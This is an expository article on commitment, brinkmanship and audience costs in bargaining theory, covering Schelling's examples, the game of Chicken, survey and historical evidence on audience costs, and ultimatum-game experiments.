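# Commitment and brinkmanship in bargaining: why partial refusal to concede can pay and total refusal fails

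## The bargaining problem and the game of Chicken

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from an agreement settle how to share the gain. A union and an employer bargain over wages, two governments over a tariff or a border, and a buyer and a seller over the price of a house. Each side would rather have a deal than none, but a larger share for one leaves less for the other.

Commitment and brinkmanship are tactics for getting the larger share. A commitment makes a later concession impossible or damaging for the person who makes it, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk, but not a certainty, of disaster to make the other side give way. Both rely on intransigence, the refusal to retreat from a stated demand. The modern study of these tactics goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the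 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics.

### The surplus and the range of deals

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses the example of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the owner would accept as little as $16,000. These figures are the parties' reservation prices, which *Bargaining Tactics* (Miller, 2005), a set of political science course notes, defines as the highest price the buyer would actually pay and the lowest the seller would actually take. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The price determines only how they split the $4,000 joint gain, called the surplus. At $17,000, the buyer gains $3,000 and the seller $1,000.

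The examples from here on use a surplus of 100 units. If bargaining ends without agreement, which is called breakdown, both sides get 0. So any division that gives each side something is better for both than breakdown.

The same reasoning applies when breakdown leaves the parties with something, as it often does. In *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of conflict, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) treat war as a costly lottery in which the winner takes all of a disputed territory and both sides pay for the fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would cost each side 20. Each then expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting and will accept no less than 30 in a settlement, so both will accept any split from 30–70 to 70–30. The surplus is 40, which is what the two would otherwise spend on the war. Setting the breakdown payoff at 0 means counting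 each side's share from its own minimum.

### Why expectations decide the outcome

No one can tell from the range alone where in it the parties will settle. In a 60–40 division, the side that gets 60 would have accepted 55 rather than lose everything, and the side that gets 40 would have accepted 35. Each side knows this about the other. Whatever the deal, at least one party would have retreated further to save it, so neither can defend its share by saying it could not have taken less. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. A party concedes because it thinks the other will not, and the other holds out because it expects the concession.

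Schelling (1980), in a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that the regress ends at some point where neither side expects the other to retreat. People find such points, usually called focal points, in features of the situation that may have little to do with either side's strength, such as a round number, a precedent or a river on the map. In the division of $100, an even split may appeal because it is fair or because the parties are equally strong, but he thought it also appealed for a simpler reason: half stands out, so two people who had to name a division without speaking could both pick it. A focal point also gives a retreating side somewhere to stop. Someone who has asked for 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there, while a fall to 49 suggests that more concessions are coming.

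Schelling's evidence for this was informal. He gave small puzzles to students and colleagues, who often matched each other's choices without communicating, and he added examples from diplomacy and war. This showed that people can coordinate in this way, but not how much focal points matter once the parties can talk and threaten. If expectations do settle the division, a bargainer can gain by changing what the other side expects, even if nothing else changes.

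### Nash equilibrium and credibility

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, uses the Nash equilibrium as its standard test of whether a set of expectations is consistent. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, justifies the test by pointing out that if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would have a reason to depart from it, and the prediction would be wrong.

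The test rules out few outcomes in bargaining, which is Schelling's indeterminacy in mathematical form. Suppose both sides write down a demand at the same moment. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, bargaining breaks down. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, but so are 80 and 20, or any other pair that adds up to exactly 100, because either side would cause breakdown by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. Even demands of 100 and 100 pass the test, because neither side can gain anything by changing its demand while the other claims everything.

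Some equilibria also depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose one side, A, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other side, B, announces beforehand that it will reject anything below 50. If A believes this, A offers 50, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if A offered 20 anyway, B would have to choose between 20 and nothing, and would do better to accept. A threat is credible if the party making it would still have a reason to carry it out when the time came, so B's threat is not credible. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed this idea into subgame perfection, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, which rules out any plan that a party would abandon when it had to act. Under this test, A can demand nearly all of the 100, and B will accept.

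### Bargaining as Chicken

The problem is easier to work with if each side has only two choices: insist on 80, or yield and take whatever the other side leaves. If one insists and the other yields, they get 80 and 20. If both yield, they split the surplus evenly. If both insist, they have claimed 160 out of 100 and bargaining breaks down. Each cell of the table lists A's share first.

| | B insists | B yields |
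|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **A yields** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Miller labels the four results, from best to worst, as win, compromise, lose and punishment (here 80, 50, 20 and 0), and he finds the same pattern in wage disputes, hostage-taking and the Cold War crisis over Berlin. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the prize, applies the game to two countries that must each decide whether to mobilise over a patch of territory. The game is Chicken only if losing is better than punishment. If a country would rather fight than suffer the humiliation of backing down, it has no reason to yield, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma instead.

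If B insists, A gets 20 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so A should yield. If B yields, A gets 80 by insisting and 50 by yielding, so A should insist. B faces the same choice. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither side randomizes: A insists and B yields, or B insists and A yields. Both avoid breakdown, but each side prefers the one in which it insists. The Academy's paper suggests that a small asymmetry, such as one country visibly having more to gain, may be enough to make everyone expect that country to stand firm.

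Without such a hint, neither side can be sure what the other will do. A third equilibrium describes this case. Let *p* be the probability that B insists. A's expected share is then:

- from insisting, 80(1 − *p*), since A gets 80 if B yields and 0 otherwise;
- from yielding, 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*).

If one of these were larger, A would simply choose it, and B could predict A's move. Uncertainty can last only where the two are equal:

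80(1 − *p*) = 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

30(1 − *p*) = 20*p*

*p* = 0.6

By symmetry, A also insists with probability 0.6. Both sides insist in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and the whole surplus is lost. Exactly one side insists in 48% of cases, and both yield in 16%. Each side expects 80 × 0.4 = 32, well below the 50 each would get if both yielded. But they cannot rely on both yielding, because a side that was sure the other would yield would insist and take 80.

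The sides need not choose at random for this to apply, because the 0.6 can stand for how likely each thinks it is that the other will hold out. It should not carry much weight as a forecast, since at exactly 0.6 neither side has a positive reason to keep to that figure. The calculation is more useful for showing how the danger changes with the stakes. If the demand is 70 instead of 80, each side insists with probability 0.4, bargaining breaks down 16% of the time, and each side expects a share of 42. If the demand is 90, bargaining breaks down 64% of the time and each side expects only 18. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that avoiding war depends as much on improving the loser's outcome as on limiting the winner's gain. Myerson gives a more extreme example, in which two people may each claim an asset worth 99. Each loses 1 if they fight over it, and anyone who defers gets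 nothing. If they have no shared understanding of whose asset it is, each claims it with probability 0.99. They then fight about 98% of the time, and on average neither gains anything.

In the table, where the demand is fixed at 80, a worse breakdown makes both sides more careful. If breakdown left each side with −100 instead of 0, each would insist only 20% of the time and the chance of breakdown would fall to 4%. But in a model by Baliga and Sjöström, where the demand can adjust and each side may try to commit itself, a worse war is more likely to happen. The worse war is, the more an uncommitted opponent will give up to avoid it, so each side has more to gain from trying to commit.

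### When refusal pays and when it fails

So far the two sides have chosen at the same time. If A instead chooses first, and B can see that A's choice is irreversible, B can only accept 20 or get nothing, so B takes 20. A gains 30 over the even split by giving up the freedom to accept less.

Schelling imagined a society in which everybody accepts an oath as absolutely binding. If each party knows the other's reservation price, the first to swear to an offer wins. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter and that the oath takes effect when signed. One party may now sign while the other's signed letter is already in the post, so both are bound to incompatible demands and there is no sale. The oath is as binding as before, but the other party learns of it too late. Schelling compared a successful commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about which of two parties could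 still have prevented an accident. A bargainer who commits tries to leave the opponent with that chance, and the opponent has to know it.

Refusing to concede therefore helps a side when its opponent can still yield and knows that it must, but destroys the surplus when neither side can yield. An opponent can yield, in this sense, only if yielding is better for it than breakdown. In the earlier war example, where each side expected 30 from fighting, a firm demand for 80 would have left the opponent 20 and so led to war, even though only one side had committed itself.

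A refusal is complete if nothing would change it. How a bargainer makes any refusal believable is a separate question, but it need not be complete to have an effect, and there are five ways in which it can be partial:

- A bargainer can limit the size of the demand, so that the other side keeps a share worth accepting.
- The refusal may have only a certain chance of holding, as in the model of Baliga and Sjöström, where each attempt at commitment succeeds with probability *q* and two attempts lead to war with probability *q*².
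- Retreat can be costly without being impossible, the case that Dutta, in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, analyses by letting each side pay a price to drop its own demand and accept the other's offer.
- The other side may be in doubt about whether it faces someone truly obstinate, who would never accept less than the stated demand whatever the consequences.
- Holding out can bring a probability of disaster instead of certain disaster, which is how brinkmanship works.

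## How a bargainer makes a refusal believable

A seller has little reason to believe a house buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000, because a buyer who would pay $20,000 could say the same. Schelling observed that people can prove a true claim more easily than a false one. A buyer can show audited accounts of his real income, but he has no such evidence for an invented one. A bargainer who wants others to believe in a limit therefore does best to make the limit real.

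Some ways of making a refusal believable don't help the bargainer. Schelling considered a buyer who likes a house because it is near his business. If he moved the business, the house would be worth only $16,000 to him, so he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. He needs a step that lowers the price he is willing to pay without lowering the value of the house to him.

### The house and the bet

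In Schelling's example, a buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house. He forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, but nothing if he buys at $16,000 or walks away.

The house is still worth $20,000 to the buyer. But at a price of $17,000 he would spend $22,000 in all, including the lost bet, and at any price above $16,000 he would do better to walk away. A seller who has seen the terms of the bet can work this out without relying on the buyer's word. The seller must then choose between $16,000 and no sale, and he sells because $16,000 is the lowest price he would accept.

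The size of the forfeit matters. Suppose it is $2,000 instead. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would spend $19,000 in all and still be $1,000 better off than without the house, so he would break his word and pay. He would do the same at any price up to $18,000, so the bet has lowered his limit only halfway from $20,000 to $16,000. A seller who understands this can turn down $16,000 and hold out for up to $18,000.

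| Forfeit | Most the buyer will pay |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | $19,000 |
| $2,000 | $18,000 |
| $3,000 | $17,000 |
| $4,000 or more | $16,000 |

The forfeit is an example of a revoking cost, which is what a bargainer loses by backing down from a stated demand. A small revoking cost can leave the buyer worse off than making no commitment. Suppose the two would have settled at $18,000 without a bet, for a gain of $2,000 each. With the $2,000 forfeit, the seller holds out and gets $17,000. The buyer pays $1,000 less but loses the forfeit, so his gain falls to $1,000. The seller also gains $1,000, and the person who took the bet gets the other $2,000.

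### What a commitment needs in order to work

A commitment has to be hard to undo, and the $5,000 bet is easier to undo than it looks. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The seller can threaten to sell at $16,000 and offer the third party $100 to release the buyer from the bet. The third party would otherwise get nothing, so he accepts, and the buyer's limit goes back to $20,000. Schelling explained that most such contracts only transfer money between people, and if everyone with an interest can join the negotiation, the range of possible deals stays the same. The buyer can protect himself by betting with someone whom the seller could reach only at great expense, or with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose business would depend on a reputation for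 never renegotiating.

The other side also has to see the commitment and understand it. If the seller doesn't know about the bet and holds out for $18,000, the buyer has to refuse a price he would gladly have paid before the bet. Schelling described a commitment the seller cannot see as a needless surrender of flexibility. A person who expects a threat therefore has some reason to be hard to reach. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the family, so Schelling suggested a law, perhaps impractical, that would confine all the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred.

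A commitment also needs to reach the other side before that side binds itself. Otherwise there may be no price that both can accept, as with the crossed letters described earlier. Schelling thought that the party known to be out of reach has an advantage here, because the opponent knows that no message can stop that party from committing. Some institutions commit early on purpose. At the time of the essay, police officers carried numbered tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver was already committed, and the driver's threats could not change that.

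Finally, the commitment has to leave a deal that the other side can accept. Schelling allowed that the bet might make his seller so angry that he would keep the house out of spite. At $16,000, the lowest price he would take, refusing would cost the seller nothing. If the buyer had committed to $16,500 instead, refusing would cost the seller $500. The buyer may also be wrong about the seller's minimum. If it is really $17,000, the bet prevents the sale even if the seller isn't angry.

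### Agents, publicity and reputation

Few house buyers commit to a maximum price by betting that they won't pay more. Schelling found it remarkable that neither individuals nor nations had a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Who can do so, and how, therefore depends mostly on institutions.

Bargainers commonly make a refusal believable by negotiating through an agent who cannot change the instructions. If a board of directors authorises someone to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing for more. Governments can use legislatures in the same way. A negotiator who is free to make the best deal available may have to give way on disputed points because the other governments expect it, but the negotiator's position is firm if the law fixes it and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. An agent may also have different incentives from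 the person it represents. A motorist settling a claim after an accident has little reason to carry out a threat to sue, but an insurance company has more reason to do so because it must protect its reputation for later accidents.

Union officials can limit their own authority by stirring up the members. In Schelling's example, a union wants a wage of $2 and expects the employer to offer $1.60. The officials persuade the members that the employer can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who accepts much less is incompetent. The officials might now lose their jobs if they accepted less, so they confront the employer with a strike they can no longer prevent.

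Publicity can also make a government's refusal to concede believable. If a country's representatives ensure that their opponents at home will accuse them of appeasement over every small concession, conceding will do them serious political harm. This works only if the public knows both the opening position and the result. A side with no public of its own may therefore press for secret talks, and both sides may prefer secrecy if they fear committing themselves to incompatible positions.

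A bargainer involved in many other negotiations can stake its reputation on being firm in this one. A union that deals with several employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with the rest, while an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make that argument. The reputation may even matter with the same opponent, if the two will meet again. Tying a demand to a principle can also make a refusal more believable. A union is unlikely to seem committed to exactly $2.07½ an hour, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well, but it may plausibly be committed to a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce that figure.

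The other side can try to loosen these commitments. It may offer fringe benefits that are hard to convert into a wage, so that the union's members cannot tell whether their officials have retreated. Or it may show that a term such as "productivity" has several meanings, one of which lets the union concede without breaking a promise. Schelling noted that a bargainer who offers an opponent such an excuse should not then treat the concession as a surrender, or the opponent will not make it.

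From the examples of the union, the legislature and public statements, Schelling drew five features that such tactics have in common:

- The bargainer has to communicate the commitment persuasively as well as make it.
- Commitments are hard to establish, and neither party knows exactly how strong they are.
- Both sides may be able to use similar tactics.
- The two sides are seldom equally able to use them. Public opinion may tie a democratic government more or less tightly than a totalitarian one.
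- All of them risk fixing a position that the other side cannot meet, which makes breakdown more likely.

### Bluffs, warnings, threats and promises

The house sale also helps distinguish commitment from warnings and bluffs. Suppose the buyer says that he will buy a similar house down the road if the price goes above $16,000. If the other house exists and he would prefer to buy it, he is giving a warning, because he is telling the seller what he already has reason to do. If there is no other house, he is bluffing. Schelling added that lying about facts is different from claiming to be determined. A buyer who says he will not go above $16,000 may sincerely expect the seller to give in, and may not know what he would do if the seller refused.

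A threat, in Schelling's sense, is a declaration that one will do something that harms both sides and that one would have no reason to do when the time came. For example, a union might threaten a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Such a threat is not credible without a commitment, while a warning needs none. The commitment also has to be conditional. The buyer in the house sale binds himself to a limit and lets the seller decide whether to accept it, but someone who makes a threat has to be bound to do harm if the other side disobeys and to refrain if it complies.

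A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can release the promiser from it. The buyer's bet would be useless if the seller could cancel it, because the seller would do so at once. A lender can safely have the power to cancel a debt, because a lender normally wants the money back. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, since nobody would lend to it otherwise. He also described a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him but cannot make the promise binding.

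A threat is less credible if its terms leave room for judgment, since both sides will want an excuse not to carry it out once it has failed to deter. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told a reward or a penalty from an ordinary decision, and Schelling therefore judged the scheme implausible. He thought small, repeated penalties often work better than a single large one. A donor is unlikely to end all aid over one misuse of funds, but it can cut aid slightly after each misuse, and the first few cuts make the later ones believable.

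### Fixed rules and last-minute ultimatums

An agent's mandate can also protect against a take-it-or-leave-it offer made just before a deadline. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) models talks with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a proposer makes an offer and a respondent accepts or rejects it. Only two deals are possible, and each side prefers a different one.

Suppose there are two rounds, delay costs nothing, and only two deals are possible: an 80–20 split in the proposer's favour or an even split. A respondent who knows it is the last round will take 20 rather than nothing, so the proposer can insist on 80 throughout.

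In Wittbrodt's model the respondent cannot tell which round it is in. This "absentmindedness" need not mean a bad memory, because Wittbrodt proves that such a respondent behaves just like one that chose a single probability of accepting the poor deal before the talks began and applied it in every round. A union committee might be in this position if its mandate lists the proposals it can accept but has no separate rule for the final day. The members know the date, but they may still turn down 20 at the last moment, and the proposer knows it.

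This makes two further equilibria possible. In the first, the proposer offers the even split at once because it expects the respondent to reject anything worse. In the second, each side is unsure what the other will do. The proposer can secure 50 in the last round by conceding, so it is indifferent only if insisting on 80 also yields 50 on average. That requires the respondent to accept the demand for 80 with probability 50/80, or 62.5%. For the respondent to be indifferent too, the proposer must concede in the last round one time in three.

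With these figures, the sides agree on 80–20 about 78% of the time and on the even split 12.5% of the time, and bargaining breaks down the remaining 9% of the time. The respondent's average share rises from 20 to about 22, while the proposer's falls from 80 to about 69. Breakdown destroys about 9 units on average. In this equilibrium, breakdown becomes more likely as the two sides become more patient and less likely as the number of rounds grows.

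The model does not determine which equilibrium will occur. An immediate 80–20 deal remains possible even when the respondent is absentminded. The advantage is also fragile if the sides can divide the surplus in any proportion. A proposer who planned to concede something later can offer slightly less than that now, and a respondent who dislikes waiting will accept it. In Wittbrodt's two-round version, if the parties are at all impatient and the proposer's offers do not depend on earlier ones, this undercutting continues until the respondent accepts a share of zero. A rigid mandate is therefore most useful where the proposer can concede only in large steps.

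### Audience costs

Political scientists have studied publicity more closely than the other devices. An audience cost is a cost that a leader's own public or members impose for revoking a commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which both sides bear the cost of delay until one concedes. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate further, and the audience cost of backing down rises as the public confrontation continues.

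Suppose a leader would lose 20 by giving up a disputed territory and 30 by fighting for it. She would rather give it up, and an opponent who knows this can ignore her threats. If she threatens war in public and would then lose another 15 by backing down, her total loss from retreat is 35, so she will fight. An opponent who would rather yield than fight should now yield. An audience cost of only 5 would not be enough, because she would lose 25 by retreating and still prefer that to war, just as the $2,000 forfeit was too small to hold the buyer to $16,000.

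Snyder and Borghard explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that Fearon thought public threats worked in two ways. They can lock a leader in, as in this example. They can also reveal that a leader was willing to fight all along, since a leader who expects to back down has more to fear from making them. Fearon inferred that democracies, whose leaders answer to voters, should win more of their crises and bluff less. But if both leaders are locked in before either learns how determined the other is, audience costs alone may make war unavoidable.

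All this depends on the public disliking empty threats more than the concession itself. A voter who wanted to defend the territory will be angry if the leader gives it up, even if the leader never made a threat. Only the extra anger caused by the broken threat is an audience cost.

### What surveys have found

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tried to measure that extra anger directly with experiments in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which the leader either stayed out from the start or made a threat and then backed down. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so a difference in approval should come from the empty threat and not from differences between the respondents. He also varied the military strength, motives and interests involved, so that respondents would not fill in these details themselves.

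Audience costs appeared across a wide range of conditions and were larger when the leader had escalated further before backing down. Respondents who disapproved often mentioned the leader's inconsistency, incompetence or loss of credibility, as the theory would predict. Party loyalty does not seem to remove the effect. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

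Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the cost of backing down with the political cost of going to war. In the numerical example, an audience cost of 15 makes the leader prefer fighting because it is larger than the gap of 10 between fighting and retreating. A survey that measures only the audience cost cannot show whether the leader would fight, so its results are a poor measure of bargaining power.

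The comparison between staying out and backing down also mixes different reactions. Some respondents may dislike the threat itself because they find it belligerent, and would disapprove even if the leader carried it out. Others may dislike inconsistency of any kind. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that people tend to disapprove of an inconsistent politician whatever the subject, so the surveys may not show any special concern for the country's reputation abroad.

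Snyder and Borghard added that a survey draws the respondent's attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. Real leaders can also explain why they backed down. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard describe, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. The surveys give good evidence that people dislike empty threats when they notice them, but much weaker evidence that this dislike is enough to keep a leader from backing down.

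### What happened in real crises

The theory is harder to test on history, because leaders who fear audience costs should avoid making threats that could incur them. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that the larger these costs are, the less often anyone will see a leader incur them. Snyder and Borghard accepted this problem but thought the theory should still face some tests, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats. They searched crises after 1945 for a case in which the public opposed military action, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case.

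Studies of crises have found that leaders avoid committing themselves. One, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, examined twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders spoke of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and nature of their response open. They gave up some credibility so that they could learn about their opponents before deciding whether to fight. The vague wording also let them back down later if they wanted to.

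Snyder and Borghard argued that the public judged leaders' policies more than their consistency. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they chose as the clearest case of an ultimatum backed by a show of force, the leader who retreated was not punished at home. When the public did want a leader to stand firm, it had usually wanted this before the threat. In Britain's 1898 confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British public and several ministers were demanding firmness before the prime minister published the government's uncompromising diplomatic letters. Schultz had instead suggested that the government tied its hands by publishing them. Snyder and Borghard concluded that audience costs played at most a secondary part, in a few cases where the public was already hawkish.

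The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which studied crises between great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. For the theory to hold in these cases, the opponent had to understand that democratic leaders would find it hard to give way "for fear of incurring audience costs", as quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*. Trachtenberg argued that opponents ignored such commitments and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Fearon had used President Kennedy's televised announcement of a blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of a leader tying his hands, but Trachtenberg found that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not given American domestic politics serious weight.

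Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had ignored how the theory had developed since 1994 and that much of his evidence was unpersuasive. Slantchev also denied that the theory implies anything about which kinds of government can generate audience costs. That may be true of the later models, but Fearon's original version did predict an advantage for democracies, so the historical criticism still counts against Fearon's prediction. Trachtenberg's choice of cases is also limited, because it leaves out disputes in which fear of a locked-in opponent prevented a crisis from starting, and crises in which both sides locked themselves in and went to war.

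Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a threatened country recognise the other leader's audience costs, an assumption that Khrushchev's behaviour had called into question. In October 2025 they presented 1,404 Americans with a scenario about a dispute over a US military base abroad. In one version, the leader of a foreign country threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw, then did nothing when it stayed. In the other, the leader made no threat. Half the respondents read that the country was a democracy and the rest that it was a dictatorship. The researchers asked respondents whether the country's own people would approve of how their leader had acted.

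The share of respondents who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points for the democracy and 30.0 for the dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before they learned how the crisis ended, respondents also judged how likely an attack was if the United States did not withdraw. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship, again with no clear difference.

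This weakens the claim that the targets of threats cannot understand audience costs, but it does not support the idea that democracies have an advantage. The respondents were also members of the public answering a direct question, whereas Khrushchev had to decide for himself whether American opinion was worth considering. A threat can also make an attack seem more likely because people take it as a sign of what the leader wants to do, so the rise in credibility need not come from audience costs.

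Countries may still differ in ways that the contrast between democracy and dictatorship does not capture. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that a public can punish a failed threat only if a free press tells it what happened. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated audience costs for each country and found that they varied with press freedom, historical rivalries, and the rules for appointing and removing leaders. In their results, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects its opponents to back down. Higher costs would nevertheless mean more peace worldwide, because they also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it. These estimates depend on the bargaining model behind them, so they are weaker evidence for the mechanism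 than a documented case of an opponent backing down because of it would be.

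## How much to demand

A bargainer whose refusal is believable still has to decide what to insist on. Textbook theory predicts that the bargainer can get nearly everything, as in the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example. This assumes that the opponent will accept a share close to zero and that the bargainer knows this. In experiments, the lowest share people will accept is usually well above zero, and outside the laboratory a bargainer seldom knows what it is.

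### What people do with a final offer

Economists test the prediction with the ultimatum game. One person, the proposer, offers a stranger, the responder, part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. The rules make the offer final, so the responder has no reason to doubt the proposer's commitment.

The German economist Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 1982. Proposers had between 4 and 10 marks to divide and offered 37% on average. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered an average of 40%, and responders rejected 16% of offers.

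*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarised several such meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and found almost the same averages. The most common offer was half, and fewer than 4% of offers gave the responder a tenth or less. In experiments where responders stated in advance the lowest share they would take, the average was 27%. Schank and Miller found it puzzling that proposers offer so much more than this. Part of the reason may be that responders differ, so many would reject an offer of 27%.

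The usual explanation for the rejections is that responders would rather lose some money than accept treatment they consider unfair. Many real people can therefore credibly threaten to refuse a low offer, unlike B in the earlier example, which cared only about its share. Proposers may share this sense of fairness, or they may only fear rejection. The dictator game helps separate these motives, because the other person has to take whatever the proposer gives. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) compared offers in the two games and found that a difference was harder to establish in less economically developed countries. In richer countries, some of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game therefore probably comes from fear of rejection.

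The payoff from an extreme demand depends on who receives it. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment with farmers in Kenya and students in the United States. When offered 10%, 58% of the students accepted but only 2% of the farmers did. Everyone accepted an offer of half. With 100 to divide, a proposer who demanded 90 from the students would have averaged 0.58 × 90 ≈ 52, slightly more than the 50 from an even split. The same demand would have averaged less than 2 from the farmers.

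Comparisons between countries need care. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite average offers as low as 26% in Peru and as high as 51% in Japan, but those studies had only 21 and 11 participants, respectively. The Japanese study found that proposers offered more in Japan than in the United States, while an earlier comparison of the two countries had found the reverse. In the pooled data, responders behaved differently across regions, but proposers did not.

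Most of these experiments used small sums, with a median of $10, so rejecting a low offer cost the responder little. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders rejected fewer offers when more money was at stake, while the share that proposers offered hardly changed. Going from the smallest sum in their data to the largest, relative to national income per person, lowered the average offer by less than 6 percentage points. But proposers made few very low offers, so there was little evidence on how responders would treat such an offer when the stakes were high.

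In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested how larger stakes affect the rejection of low offers. They ran the experiment in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India, with much larger stakes than earlier studies, and set up the game so that proposers would often make low offers. Responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the stakes were high, and rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. Most people will therefore accept an unfair share if refusing it would lose them enough money, and the textbook prediction becomes more accurate as that amount rises. A union or a government with a reputation to protect may still refuse where an individual playing once with a stranger would not.

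### When the other side's minimum is unknown

Suppose A makes one firm demand and knows only that the lowest share B will accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. If A demands 40, B gets 60 and always accepts. If A demands 50, B refuses if its minimum is above 50, which happens one time in six.

For any demand *d* of 40 or more, B's share is 100 − *d*, and B accepts with probability (100 − *d*)/60. A's average share is therefore *d*(100 − *d*)/60.

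| A's demand | Chance that B accepts | A's average share | B's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 83% | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 60 | 67% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 70 | 50% | 35 | 15 |
| 80 | 33% | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 17% | 15 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A's best demand is 50. Raising the demand by 1 gains A one more unit if B still accepts, but adds a 1 in 60 chance that A loses everything it would have received. At a demand of 40, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 40/60, or about 0.67, so A should ask for more. At 50, the expected gain and loss are both about 0.83. Above 50, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, because A has more to lose and B is less likely to accept.

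A should accept some risk of breakdown, but it gains very little by doing so. Raising its demand from 40 to 50 adds 1.7 to A's average share and cuts B's by 18.3. A should not demand more than 60, since it would do better by demanding 40 and running no risk.

Whether any risk is worth taking depends on what A knows about B's minimum and on how bad breakdown would be. If B's minimum were equally likely to be anything from 30 to 60, each unit A demanded above 40 would add a 1-in-30 chance of breakdown, so A should demand only 40. A should also stop at 40 in the original example if breakdown would leave it with a loss of 20 or more instead of nothing. If B would always accept 30, A could safely demand 70, and demanding more would lower its average payoff.

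The simple assumption that every minimum is equally likely is not far from how people behave. In Schank and Miller's data, the rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise. Responders turn down most of the smallest offers and hardly any that give them at least half. If the line ran exactly from certain rejection of an offer of 0 to certain acceptance of an offer of 50, a demand for 50 would earn 50, a demand for 60 would average 48, and a demand for 90 would average 18. On these figures, even a proposer who cared nothing for fairness would offer half.

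The calculation treats B's minimum as fixed. But in Dutta's model, an extreme demand also makes the opponent less willing to concede, and a reputation for obstinacy tends to work better with a moderate demand.

Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, analysed a similar choice in a model where the sides can keep making offers. Either side can also stop bargaining and try to impose a settlement, for example through a court or a war, at a cost that only it knows. A side that expects more from this than from ordinary bargaining generally accepts the current offer or tries to impose a settlement instead of making a counteroffer, so the other side does best by choosing its offer as if it were final.

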